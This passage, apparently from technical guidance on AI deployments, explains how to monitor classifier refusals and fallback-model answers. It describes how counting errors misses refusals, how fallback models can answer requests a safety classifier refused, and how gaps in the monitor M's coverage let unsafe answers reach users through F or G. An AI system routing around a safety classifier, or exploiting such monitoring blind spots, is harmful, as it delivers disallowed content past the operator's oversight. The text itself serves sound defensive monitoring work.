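### Monitoring refusals and fallback answers

A request refused by a classifier returns status code 200, the same as a successful answer, so a monitoring system that counts errors will miss it. Batch jobs also give refused requests the result type "succeeded". A new classifier could therefore decline a third of an application's requests while the error rate stayed at zero.

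Anthropic therefore recommends an alert that measures the gap between refusals and answers from fallback models. With 100 refusals and 90 fallback answers, ten requests probably went unanswered.

Two details of Anthropic's server-side feature can distort the gap between refusals and fallback answers. First, sticky routing sends later turns of a conversation straight to the fallback model, which adds fallback answers without adding refusals. If 40 such turns occurred in the same hour, there would be 130 fallback answers to 100 refusals, which would hide the ten unanswered requests. Second, if every model declines, the usage record still contains a `fallback_message` entry for the last one. A program that counted these entries without checking the stop reason would record a refusal as an answer. Tracking each request from its first refusal to its final result avoids both problems.

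A safety team needs a different alert. For a school that wants certain questions to go unanswered, a small gap is a bad sign because it means other models are answering what the first one refused. The school should track, by category, the requests that were answered after a classifier declined them.

Even that alert would miss the failure in the example stack. L rejects the disallowed request before M sees it, so there is no refusal to record. The operator has to look for answers with no recorded pass from M. The gateway could also withhold those answers, much as He and Yu's gate blocks any action without valid votes. That would stop the unsafe answers that reach users through F or G, but also every harmless answer from B until the operator extended M to check B's traffic.
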